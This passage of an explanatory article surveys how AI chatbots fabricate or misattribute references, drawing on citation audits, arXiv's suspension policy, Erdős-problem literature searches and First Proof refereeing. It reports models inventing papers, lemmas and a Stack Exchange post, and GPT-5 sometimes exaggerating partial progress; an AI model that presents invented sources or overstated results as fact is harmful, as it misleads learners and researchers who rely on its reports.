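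The likely reason is that models repeat works they have memorised, while the references they invent change from one answer to the next. Models are more likely to have memorised famous works, so a real but little-known paper may well appear only once. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more titles than most pairs did, and agreement between two such closely related models is weaker evidence that a reference is real than agreement between models from different companies.

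### Wrong details in references to real papers

A reference to a real paper can still give the wrong journal or leave out half the authors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured such errors with web search switched on. BibTeX is a format for storing references, which mathematicians use with the typesetting system LaTeX. The researchers gave three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the titles of 931 real papers, with the first author or two of each, and asked for BibTeX entries. Since every paper existed, the test measures corrupted details and doesn't measure how often the models would invent a work.

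The models got 83.6% of the details right and omitted another 10.1%. A further 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented, and 1.0% belonged to a different paper or version. Every detail was correct in 50.9% of the entries.

An entry had about eight details to check, so if errors were independent, only about 0.836⁸, or 24%, of the entries would have been entirely correct. The true share was twice as high because errors clustered. When a model got the first author or the year wrong, it usually got the journal and the DOI wrong too, as one would expect if it had described another paper. In other entries, a single number was wrong. Models also confused related journals, such as *Physical Review A* and *Physical Review Letters*.

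Little-cited and recent papers fared worse, even though the models could search for them:

| Papers | Details correct | Page numbers correct | Entries entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% | 60–68% |
| Little cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 43–50% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% | 23–39% |

The ranges in the last column are for the three models. Some of these errors are minor. A missing issue number seldom stops anyone from finding a paper, and most of the titles marked down had only small differences in formatting. The scoring of author lists was generous, though, because only the first surname had to be right, as it was in about 91% of entries. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname, the figure fell to about 80%, and the most common fault was an incomplete list.

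The papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The models got 86.8% of details right in quantum computing, the closest of these fields to mathematics. About 45% of the quantum computing papers first sampled existed both on arXiv and in a journal, as many mathematics papers do, and the researchers accepted the details of either version. That would be too lenient for someone looking up a theorem by its number, which can differ between versions.

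### Counts in mathematics

Nobody appears to have published a count like Naser's for mathematics with a recent model. The evidence consists of a few informal tests of early versions of ChatGPT, none of which gives a comparable rate.

The most alarming findings are in an article by Schmidt and Meir, which the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* accepted in 2023. They found that practically all of ChatGPT's research-level references were fake, but they give no exact count. They cite a medical study whose researchers could not locate 28 of 178 references from ChatGPT, or 16%, and write that their own rate was "much closer to 100%". Their observations come from two long conversations, one of which began as a genuine enquiry, so they cover only a few topics. The medical researchers also asked different questions, so the gap may not be due to mathematics as such.

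In those conversations, ChatGPT also invented other things that a student of mathematics might meet. When asked for the MathSciNet review of a paper, it usually made one up, with a false catalogue number. The DOIs it gave were almost always wrong. When Schmidt and Meir supplied only a DOI or an arXiv number, it often summarised a paper that did not exist. Yet it could recite W. B. Yeats's poem "The Second Coming" without a mistake, and they could not explain why it managed a poem but not an arXiv abstract. A likely explanation is that the poem appears many times in the training text.

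Devlin reports a milder result in *ChatGPT*, a column for the Mathematical Association of America. While preparing a proposal for a new popular book, Devlin, a mathematician, asked ChatGPT for the ten most successful books of the past decade on a few themes, including algebra and history. The list was "almost perfect". Devlin removed one older book that had only come out in a new edition, added one that was missing, and checked on Amazon that all the titles existed. But when pressed for Devlin's own books and papers on certain topics, ChatGPT made up titles, often using words from real titles by Devlin or Devlin's collaborators.

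The contrast fits the pattern in other fields, since bestsellers are mentioned far more often than one mathematician's papers. Devlin also asked for the ten most influential set theorists of the past seventy years. ChatGPT left out Robert Solovay, whom Devlin considers the dominant figure of the period, and included four people whose work predated it. All ten were real set theorists, so a newcomer who looked them up would have found nothing wrong. Devlin concluded that such a tool could save an expert time but was "a recipe for disaster" for a novice.

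Rates from other fields, even Naser's for AI, may not apply to mathematics. Much of the research in both AI and mathematics is free on arXiv, but far fewer web pages discuss a typical mathematics paper than a typical AI paper. Counting the invented references among a few hundred on, say, functional analysis would be more useful than relying on a rate from another field.

### References in finished papers

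For published work, the largest count is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mostly social science and law) and PubMed Central (published biomedical papers).

A program first searched for each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. Many of the rest were non-academic sources, such as web pages, or titles that the program had extracted incorrectly from the reference. A language model then removed the non-academic items and cleaned up the titles, after which 1.54% were still unmatched. The researchers searched for these in Google Scholar and kept only the ones they could not confirm there.

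An unmatched reference may still be real, because some works are missing from every database and some authors misspell titles. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until late 2022, before chatbots came into wide use. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier share as ordinary error and subtract it from later ones. If, hypothetically, 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to AI. The method estimates how many references are false but doesn't identify which ones.

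By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. The arXiv papers in the study had about 30 references each, so 0.39% means roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. For all of 2025, the researchers estimate 146,932 invented references across the four collections. Most of the growth was in papers with only a few unmatched references, and papers in which at least half were unmatched remained rare.

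The subtraction would overstate AI's effect if something else had also raised the number of unmatched references after 2022. This is less likely because the excess was larger in arXiv subfields where the wording of abstracts suggested more AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same held for individual papers. The method checks only whether a title exists, so it misses real titles with the wrong authors or year and real papers cited for results they do not contain.

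Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, checked references by hand in a much smaller field, computing education research. At its main conference, they confirmed 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 papers and 17 in the 2026 papers. The 17 appeared in 2.3% of that year's papers. One paper elsewhere in the field cited a nonexistent replication study of programming mistakes and attributed it to "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly", a scrambled version of the name of Andrew Luxton-Reilly, one of the researchers who did the checking.

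Their work also shows why automatic counts need a baseline. Among 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records, 229 were correct in the paper itself, and the publisher's data was wrong. Denny and colleagues included some references with a real title and false authors, which Zhao's method would not catch. But they searched by hand only for references that a program had already flagged, so they probably missed some.

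### Mathematics papers on arXiv

Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate for mathematics from arXiv papers, but they show it only in a chart and don't give the number in the text. They write that the rates in computer science and the social sciences are markedly higher than in other fields. Since computer science makes up a large part of arXiv, the rate for mathematics is probably below the overall 0.39%.

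That estimate is less secure than the others. Zhao and colleagues warn that their program may fail to recognise real references in heavily mathematical documents and in fields where references often omit titles. For example, a title containing formulas may look different in the paper and in the database. The subtraction fully removes the effect of such failures only if they were equally common in 2021 and 2025. If a change in the mix of papers made them more or less common, the result for mathematics would be off by the difference, which could be large compared with a rate of a few tenths of a percent.

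People whose papers contained invented references tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, the last authors on these papers had 62.1% fewer earlier publications, counting work up to 2022, than last authors on papers from the same time and field. Mathematics papers usually list authors alphabetically, so the last author is often not the senior one, but the researchers report similar results for other positions in the list. They suggest that newcomers are more willing to use AI and know the literature less well, which makes false titles harder for them to spot. The data cannot separate these explanations. Either would be a reason for a self-taught reader to be careful, since someone new to a subject knows few titles to check a suggestion against.

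### Invented works in Google Scholar

Neither moderators nor journals catch most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv ended up on the site, although manuscripts rejected by its moderators did have a higher rate of them. By August 2025, that rate was 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted manuscripts. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references with the versions that journals published, and 85.3% of those references were still there.

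Google Scholar builds entries partly from the reference lists of papers, so a work that nobody wrote can get an entry because someone cited it. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of such entries had risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. A learner who looks up a suspicious title on Google Scholar may find an entry that seems to confirm the work exists, even though there is no text to read.

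This also means their own estimate may be too low, because they accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had consistently cited a work with that title. An invented work that several authors had copied would pass. Future models could also learn such titles from their training text. Until now, fabricated titles have usually been recognizable by their rarity, but a widely copied one could start to recur across models, and agreement between chatbots would then be weaker evidence that a reference is real than it was in Naser's audit.

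### arXiv's penalty

arXiv now suspends authors who submit invented references. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, set out the penalty in a series of posts that FlowingData (2026) reproduces. Everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of its contents, however they were produced, and that includes incorrect references. If a submission shows beyond dispute that its authors did not check what a language model wrote, they are banned for a year. After that, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will take them.

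arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the threshold to CERN Courier (2026) as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Citations of nonexistent papers count as such evidence, and so do leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. A wrong page number would presumably not. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program and through complaints from readers.

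arXiv still allows authors to use AI as a tool to support their research, as Boboris (2026) repeats in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's own blog. The post also announces a stricter limit on how many papers one person can submit, as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had reached 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many as two years before, and produced almost 9,000 support requests that month. Research integrity experts doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

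Zhao and colleagues' figures end in August 2025, nine months before Dietterich's posts, so we cannot tell from them whether the threat of a ban has made authors more careful. Papers posted before then keep their reference lists unless the authors replace them.

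## How much does web search help?

Web search makes a chatbot much less likely to invent a reference, but does less to stop it from citing a real work for something the work does not contain. *MagTrace* (2026), a study of the literature on magnetism, counted a citation as sound only if the paper existed, met the study's criteria and supported the claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, citations scored 0.425 when a model answered from memory, 0.812 after a single search and 0.867 for a full research agent.

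Some of the unsound citations were to real papers whose abstracts contradicted the claim. Among citations with an abstract, these made up 21 of 122 (17%) when the model answered from memory, 65 of 1,274 (5%) after one search and 36 of 550 (7%) with the full agent. The full agent's longer procedure therefore did not make contradictions any rarer than a single search did. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for mathematics.

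### What happens during a search

When a chatbot searches, the model writes the query, then chooses which results to open based on their titles and short extracts. After reading those pages, it may search again with new queries before answering. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (Henkel, 2025) describes the "deep research" modes of Google and OpenAI, which work like this for 5 to 15 minutes. Google's mode first shows the user a research plan that they can correct, and both modes end with a summary that links to its sources.

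Errors can enter at every step. The model may skip the search, or it may add references from memory to the ones it has found, and the two kinds can look alike in a list. The query may also use the wrong words. If a reader asks about functions whose value at a point equals their average around it, a query without the term "harmonic function" could return pages about statistics.

The model then has to choose among the results, often from little more than titles and abstracts. An abstract states a paper's main result and leaves out most of the rest, so a paper that contains the right lemma can look irrelevant. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested how well AI agents find papers that could inspire new research. The agents normally saw only titles and abstracts. In a variation they could read more, but each reading stopped after 12,000 characters, about 41% of the body of a typical paper. With such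 a limit, an agent reading a mathematics paper could miss a lemma in the last section.

An abstract can also mislead a chatbot that has found the right paper. Suppose the abstract describes the solutions of some equation as smooth, but the paper's theorem covers only two dimensions. A chatbot that has read only the abstract may report that the result holds in every dimension, and give a correct title and a working link.

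A model that searches the web may still be unable to read the paper. Many journals charge for access and show everyone else just the abstract. Old papers are often scanned images, and software that converts them to text can garble the formulas. *ReviewPilot* (2026) presents a system for extracting data from scientific studies. When the full paper is unavailable, the system's instructions allow the model to record only what the abstract states or necessarily implies, and require it to leave everything else blank. The model may then look for a preprint or another page about the same paper, but it must give a web address and an exact quotation for each fact it takes from there. An ordinary chatbot may well guess the missing information.

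The pages a search finds can also be wrong. Henkel warns that models may present errors from the articles they find as facts. Zhao and colleagues found Google Scholar entries for nonexistent works, and these can appear in search results.

### Aletheia and the pretzel knots

The Google DeepMind paper *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent that writes a proof, checks it and revises it until the proof passes the check or the agent runs out of attempts. The researchers found that without search, the underlying model often hallucinated, mostly by producing false citations.

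Their example concerns a pretzel knot, which consists of several twisted pairs of strands joined side by side. The question was whether the knot with twists of −3, 5 and 13 has "infinite order in the smooth concordance group", which roughly means that no number of copies tied in a row bounds a smooth disc in four-dimensional space. A model without internet search answered that it does, by Theorem 3.1 of "Ozsváth-Szabó and Rasmussen invariants of some pretzel knots", by C. Livingston and S. Naik, in *Algebraic & Geometric Topology* 13 (2013), pages 1115–1124.

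No such paper exists. Charles Livingston and Swatee Naik are real knot theorists who published "Ozsváth-Szabó and Rasmussen invariants of doubled knots" in the same journal in 2006. The model had apparently changed the kind of knot in that title to match the question. It also supplied a theorem number, which made the citation appear to complete the proof.

Feng and colleagues report that internet access alone was not enough, but that citations with invented titles or authors became much rarer after they trained the model extensively to use tools, including Google Search and web browsing. The remaining errors were subtler, such as crediting a real paper by Galambos with a result it does not contain.

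They give no rate for either kind of error, before or after the training, so we can't tell how many invented papers remained or whether misquotations became more frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 citations included 20 invented papers and 10 misquoted ones before the training, and that the training cut the invented papers to 2. Misquotations would rise from a third of the errors to five sixths, even if there were still only 10 of them.

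Feng and colleagues also do not explain why access to search was not enough on its own. A likely reason is that a model that has learned to write references from memory will keep doing so whenever one comes easily, even when it can search. It has to learn when to search and to copy what it finds. Petrov and colleagues suspected the opposite problem in Gemini's olympiad proofs, that the model was used to searching and had to work without it. Developers have presumably trained today's leading chatbots to use search, but users cannot tell how thoroughly.

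A correctly quoted theorem may still not establish what the reader needs. *Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed citations to outside results from steps in published proofs and asked models to find a theorem that would justify each step. Any suitable source counted, even if the original paper had cited a different one. In one algebra example, the missing theorem holds when a certain whole number is at least 4, so a source that proved it only for 5 and above might not justify the step.

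The best model succeeded in 14 of 200 cases (7.0%). Models much more often supplied a statement that was in its source, but the statement usually did not fit the step. Lyu and colleagues ran every query through the same fixed search system, so the figure does not measure the chatbots' own search. The task is also much harder than finding a textbook. It resembles finding the source of a claim that a research paper introduces with "it is well known that".

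### Lost solutions to Erdős problems

Search can also turn up real mathematics that specialists have missed. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed problems in dozens of scattered papers, and the solutions are just as scattered. At the end of October 2025, a website run by Thomas Bloom listed 1,105 of these problems, 685 as open. "Open" meant roughly that at least one mathematician had looked for a published solution and not found one. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney spent some time on Problem 490 before finding that a 1976 paper, "On a problem of P. Erdős", had already solved it.

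Sawhney later gave ChatGPT a screenshot of Problem 339. "It just told me there was a reference," Sawhney told Scientific American. The problem comes from a 100-page paper with around 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search for every problem that the site listed as open. They gave the model a link or screenshot and told it to look for a solution even though the problem was labeled open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to 10 problems that the site had not marked as solved, and notable partial progress on 10 more.

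Several of these papers would have been hard to find by keyword, because they use different words from the problem. In Problem 515, f is a function that is given by a power series on the whole complex plane and is not a polynomial. The question is whether there is always a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0. A 1984 paper answers a more general question about integrals of e^(−F), where F is "subharmonic", meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average on the circle. The function F = λ log|f| is subharmonic and makes e^(−F) equal to |f|^(−λ), so the problem is a special case. The paper doesn't mention Erdős or the problem.

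A model can help with such a mismatch in two ways. It can search for terms that the problem never uses, and it can compare a paper's theorem with the problem even if the notation is different. For Problem 750, GPT-5 also supplied a missing step. The partial result that Sawhney and Sellke describe needs a graph in which any m points include about m/2 with no edges between them. GPT-5 found a 1982 paper, co-written by Erdős, about a graph in which one can split nearly all of any m points into two groups with no edges inside either group. The larger group then has the required size.

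People still had to confirm each find. For Problem 515, Sawhney and Sellke had to check that the 1984 paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows a function to equal minus infinity, as log|f| does wherever f is zero. GPT-5 pointed them to the passages that settled this, and later found a 256-page survey that makes the same connection on page 27. The answer to Problem 1043 was a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the MathSciNet review did not mention it. Most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 translated and explained the proofs, and Sawhney and Sellke then verified them.

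Sawhney and Sellke write that the references were generally accurate, and that they never saw GPT-5 pretend to have found one, although it sometimes exaggerated partial progress. These observations don't give a fabrication rate, because the pair used GPT-5 to filter some of the answers automatically, which may have removed bad references before anyone read them, and they don't count the answers they rejected. Half of the paper's authors, including Sellke, work at OpenAI. The 20 finds are still strong evidence that search can locate a real result from its statement alone, since anyone can check the cited papers.

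### Finding a solution and producing one

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced these finds on social media, and many people took them to mean that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems itself. Bloom objected that the model had found papers he had not known about. Anyone reading a chatbot's answer can make the same mistake, because a proof copied from a paper may look identical to one the model worked out itself.

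Even experts find it hard to tell whether an AI has solved a problem itself or found an existing solution. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described one Erdős problem that AI had solved more or less by itself, but added that in most earlier cases someone had later found a solution in the literature. Aletheia's run on 700 problems listed as open led to 13 results, eight of which already had published solutions, according to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in mathematics.

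Jiang and colleagues also counted the entries in a wiki where mathematicians record AI work on Erdős problems. By 30 June 2026, it had 84 records of AI-assisted literature searches, covering 77 problems. It also listed 57 problems that AI had worked on with little human involvement and for which no comparable literature was known, and another 24 for which comparable literature came to light afterwards. These counts are not success rates, because contributors chose what to record, nobody listed all the attempts, and the records include partial and incorrect results as well as full solutions.

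AI has since produced important solutions of its own. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a collection of hard open problems for testing AI, notes that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques, but names the unit distance conjecture as a clear exception. A proof from a current model that looks new may therefore be new. A learner who wants to read more about it, or give credit for it, still needs to know whether somebody published it first.

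A model may not name its source even when there is one, and it may invent one. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about cliques, which are sets of two or more points with all the edges between them. A parity check picks some edges in advance, and a clique passes if it contains an even number of them. They asked how many checks are needed so that no clique in a graph on n points passes them all. It is easy to show that n checks are enough. GPT-5 answered firmly that one could not do much better, and cited a Stack Exchange post in which one of the two had supposedly asked the same question and received the answer n. GPT-5 had invented both the post and its answer.

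When Guruswami and Gopalan challenged it, GPT-5 gave an elegant and correct proof that at least half of n checks, rounded down, are needed. They then showed that this many suffice. They were excited to have an exact answer, until they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. GPT-5 had given no source when asked for a proof, but when GPT-5 Pro was asked in a new conversation whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper *Graph-Codes* and the theorem number.

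### Advice from two mathematicians

Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, had reached a similar conclusion in August 2025. *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2025) recommends chatbots for finding papers but not for reading them. Pixton had been looking for a natural vector space of polynomials whose dimension is the number of spanning trees of a graph. (A spanning tree joins all the points without forming a loop, so a triangle has three.) This idea is hard to put into keywords, but a chatbot suggested a few papers that contained exactly what Pixton wanted.

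Pixton warns, however, that the summaries that come with such suggestions "will very often have inaccurate details", and that one still has to read the papers. In general, chatbots are most useful when their output is easy to verify. A reader can check in a minute that a suggested paper exists and is about graphs, but needs much longer to judge whether a chatbot has restated its main theorem correctly.

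Pixton also advises extreme caution about learning an unfamiliar subject directly from a chatbot. In Pixton's own field, first answers were mostly right, but after one or two further questions the model mixed up definitions and confidently made false claims. Pixton was writing about models such as GPT-5-Thinking and also considered them of little use for proofs, which is no longer true of the best models. The warning about summaries may be less outdated, since Feng and colleagues still found a model trained to search misquoting papers in 2026.

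According to Henkel's guide, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to recall where a theorem appears with search switched off, it often gave a plausible source on the right subject that did not contain the result. Even after the user uploaded the right document, the model sometimes failed to find the theorem there, or kept referring to a passage that didn't exist. Henkel attributes this partly to the earlier answer, which stays in the conversation and influences later ones, and advises starting a new chat.

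Henkel recommends uploading a document one already has and turning search off. The model then works from the supplied text and can find a theorem even if the user describes it in different notation. Henkel does not trust it with complicated graphs or commutative diagrams, which it may describe plausibly without having read them. Both mathematicians wrote from experience and did not count errors, so their advice indicates where to expect errors but not how many.

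### Search engines for theorems

General search engines return pages, but a reader often wants one statement inside a page. Two recent search engines index individual statements. Alexander and colleagues built one of them, TheoremSearch, from 9.2 million theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries, nearly all from arXiv papers. A language model wrote a short, plain description of each. A second model turns the descriptions and users' queries into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The engine then returns the closest matches. A user can type "a rational variety is simply connected" and see the original statements, each with a link to its paper.

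To test it, three mathematicians wrote 111 queries describing theorems from memory, without looking at the database. The table shows the share of queries for which the right item appeared among the first results.

| Tool | What it had to find | First result | First 10 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremSearch | Theorem | 17.1% | 38.7% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | Theorem | 17.1% | 25.2% | 27.0% |
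| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | Theorem | 11.7% | 18.0% | 19.8% |
| TheoremSearch | Paper | 24.3% | 50.5% | 56.8% |
| Google, limited to arXiv | Paper | 16.2% | 37.8% | 37.8% |

TheoremSearch and Gemini were equally good at putting the right theorem first. TheoremSearch did better in the longer list, which suits a reader who can look through twenty statements and recognise the right one. Recognising it is harder for a beginner than for the mathematicians who wrote the queries. Gemini did worse partly because it listed several theorems from the same paper in a row, and so covered about 11 papers per query, compared with 17 for TheoremSearch.

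The comparison also favoured TheoremSearch, because Alexander and colleagues had confirmed that every theorem was in its database, while the chatbots had to search the web. Both chatbots now have stronger successors. Even so, all 111 theorems in this test existed, so a chatbot's failure to find one using search was very poor evidence that the theorem did not exist.

One can also connect TheoremSearch to a chatbot. When Alexander and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 a research question in algebraic geometry, it gave a confident wrong answer. With access to the database, it answered correctly and cited theorems by number. This is one example that they chose themselves, but it suggests that some mathematical errors come from lacking access to the right paper.

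The other engine, *Matlas*, covers 8.07 million statements from 435,000 journal papers and 1,900 textbooks. Each statement is meant to be readable by itself. If a theorem refers to "a space as in Definition 2.1", the software writes the definition into the statement, along with anything the definition depends on. This could help someone who would otherwise miss a condition stated ten pages earlier. A language model does the rewriting, though, so the result may differ from what the author wrote. The paper on *Matlas* includes no test of how often the engine finds the right result.

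### Famous and freely available work

Web search may lead a learner only to work that is already famous or free, and there is some evidence for this. The models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested had web search but still got more details wrong for rarely cited papers than for highly cited ones. When the full text costs money, a model may have to rely on the abstract.

The theorem engines also have gaps. TheoremSearch depends on arXiv, which began in 1991, so it usually contains an older theorem only if a later paper restates it. *Matlas* goes back to 1826, but only for 180 journals. A journal qualified only if its papers from 2007 to 2021 had more than 50 citations in the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's main conference. This rule favours prestigious journals. The project also obtained only 1,900 of the 3,300 textbooks on its list.

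The Erdős finds show that the bias is not absolute, since one answer was a side comment from 1961 that relied on a paper in German. But we know about those papers because the search found them, and nobody knows how many other solutions it missed among the 685 open problems. People discovered some misses later, when an AI system solved a problem that turned out to have been solved already. For example, Aletheia solved Problem 397, which Erdős had listed as open since 1980, but the problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

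A preference for famous books does little harm when a learner wants a first textbook. For the proof of a standard fact, free lecture notes can be as good as the original paper if they state the same theorem with the same hypotheses. The bias matters more when the learner wants the original source or wants to know whether a result exists. Bloom, Tao and others now post their failed AI searches on the Erdős site, and Sawhney and Sellke call such a failure a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. A beginner's failed search is weaker evidence, because a beginner is less likely to notice that the query used the wrong term.

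## Does the cited paper contain the claimed theorem?

When a chatbot can search the web, most of the papers it cites exist, but the reader still has to find out whether they contain the claimed theorem. The best evidence comes from research-level proofs that experts have read closely, and little of it is given as percentages. While developing QED, their proof-writing system, An and colleagues found errors in "a high percentage" of the references that strong models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave without a separate check. They give no count, so "high" could mean 30% or 80%. The phrase also covers very different kinds of error. A reader notices a dead link at once but may need an afternoon to establish that a long paper lacks the theorem.

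An and colleagues also tested QED with some of its rules removed. One rule requires the model to state each cited theorem exactly, say where it appears, and show that its conditions hold. Without that rule, the model cited results but didn't state them precisely. In some attempts it misstated a theorem, which invalidated the step that used it. In others the theorem did apply, but the explanation had so little detail that an expert would have struggled to verify it. When the researchers instead removed QED's separate citation check, one attempt relied on a theorem found only in unpublished research notes for a key step. The theorem may well be true, but readers couldn't check it independently.

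These tests covered two problems, both in probability, and An and colleagues picked them partly because QED had solved both. So we know which errors can appear without the rules, but not how often.

### Lemmas that are not in the paper

Mathematicians have documented many such errors in First Proof, a series of tests built on unpublished research questions. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted the first ten questions in *First Proof*. They had already solved all ten, with proofs of roughly five pages or less, and kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while other people tried the questions. They also gave the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and each question's author commented on the answers.

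Andrew Blumberg's Question 5 belongs to a branch of topology that studies spaces together with their symmetries. It asks for a new version of the "slice filtration", a tool that Michael Hill, Michael Hopkins and Douglas Ravenel used to settle nearly all of a decades-old problem. The best answers got the definition and the main statement essentially right. But some others attributed nonexistent lemmas to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and one credited the result to a paper that does not exist. Blumberg doesn't say how many answers had these faults.

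The invented lemmas would waste more of a reader's time than the invented paper. A reader who searched zbMATH Open would quickly have reason to doubt that the paper exists. But the lemmas are attributed to the three topologists' best-known article, which is real and about 260 pages long, and someone new to the subject could search it for a long time before concluding that a lemma isn't there.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test of four systems on ten new problems, with results published in June. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times to plan, write and check a proof. The four systems produced 39 solutions. At least two experts refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was correct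 or needed only minor repairs.

OpenAI prompted ChatGPT to give a complete proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement, and the harnesses tried to check their own citations. But referees kept finding citations of papers that do not contain the claimed results.

The plainest case is Problem 4, in which Larry Guth asked what must be true of the side lengths of two four-dimensional boxes if the first can be mapped onto the second without enlarging any area. ChatGPT quoted a theorem and credited it to Proposition 9.1 of "Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles", a real paper by Guth that contains no such statement. The quoted theorem was essentially equivalent to the problem, so only a trivial deduction remained. All three referees noticed. A student who checked only that the paper existed, was by Guth and covered the right subject would have found nothing wrong.

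In Problem 3, the missing lemmas hid an unsolved question. Suppose some nonnegative weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability p, so that the kept weights add up to p on average. The question is for which p the kept total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. The bound fails for p = 0.6, for example, because with two weights of ½ the total reaches 0.6 only if both are kept, which has probability 0.36.

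ChatGPT and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, both reduced the difficult range of p to two lemmas credited to earlier work. The referees could not find these lemmas in the cited sources, and they constructed a counterexample to one of the harness's lemmas. One of ChatGPT's lemmas would, even in a slightly weakened form, imply a version of Csóka's conjecture, which is open. Anyone who accepted that citation would have believed that this version had already been proved.

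A theorem may be true even if the cited paper doesn't contain it. On Problem 8, about abstract structures called matroids, a harness called ProofCouncil relied on a "fact" and cited two sources for it. One source proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the general statement is probably true, but after a lot of time they had only some ideas for a proof. Readers can easily misjudge a source that proves a special case, because its theorem looks very much like the one cited.

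A source may also contain a result without a proper proof. Martin Hairer, who posed Question 1 in the first batch, had posted a note on his personal homepage with a very short sketch of the answer. ChatGPT quoted the note and wrote that it contained a detailed proof. The note did contain the result, but someone hoping to learn the argument would have found only an outline.

A chatbot can also cite a paper for a definition that the paper doesn't contain. Problem 10 concerns "proper proximality", a property of certain algebras of operators. A Princeton harness invented a definition of it and cited a paper that predates the general definition, so its whole argument was about something else. Technical faults had corrupted parts of that system's run. A learner may be more likely to accept a false definition than a false theorem, because a definition has no proof that might look suspicious.

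### Real theorems in the wrong place

Even a correctly quoted theorem does not apply if its hypotheses do not hold. Some answers to Question 7 of the first batch relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, which for a polyhedron is the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. If one space covers another twice, so that each point below has two points above it, the upper space has twice the Euler characteristic because it has twice as many vertices, edges and faces.

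That argument works only when there are finitely many pieces to count. One can often still define the Euler characteristic of an infinite space in other ways, but the doubling rule may fail. Shmuel Weinberger, who asked the question, describes an infinite space and its double cover that both have Euler characteristic 1. A reader who looked up the rule would find that it is a standard theorem. To catch the error, they would also have to notice the word "finite" in the hypotheses and realise that the space in the proof is infinite.

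The Princeton harness made a similar error with a theorem about paper Möbius bands, which are strips of paper with their ends joined after a half twist. Richard Schwartz had proved that a smooth one must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. In his Problem 2, the strip instead consists of triangles, and the map into space shortens one edge of each triangle and lengthens the other two. The published theorem does not cover these maps because it assumes that the paper bends without stretching, but the harness applied it anyway. The other three systems reworked Schwartz's proof for the new setting, and the referees accepted their solutions with minor revisions.

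The subtlest example was in Problem 5, which asks whether a certain random process can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a distribution over its possible states that does not change with time. ChatGPT cited a result that holds for almost every starting state as if it held for every starting state. "Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability under the known equilibrium is zero. Those exceptions matter because a second equilibrium could consist entirely of them. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate, although ChatGPT had identified the step as the "key point" in its solution.

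Sometimes the theorem applies to a different question from the one the user asked. Question 3 of the first batch concerned a family of "interpolation" polynomials, but models often replaced them with the ordinary versions, for which a published paper already had the answer. An and colleagues also saw models change a quantifier, add an assumption, or present a proof of a special case as a proof of the whole theorem. In such cases, the reader can confirm that the citation matches its source and still not have an answer to the original question.

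Other errors of attribution did less damage. ChatGPT credited Michael Sadowsky with a smooth paper Möbius band, but his construction was less smooth than the argument required, and Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver gave the first smooth one in 1977. Elsewhere it cited a real theorem without properly saying where in the paper to find it. The referees could easily correct the Möbius band citation and did not lower the grade for it. The organisers had told them that a comprehensible and correct solution should never rank below "minor revisions", however bad its citations, so a good grade in this test is not evidence of good references.

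### "A fundamental result"

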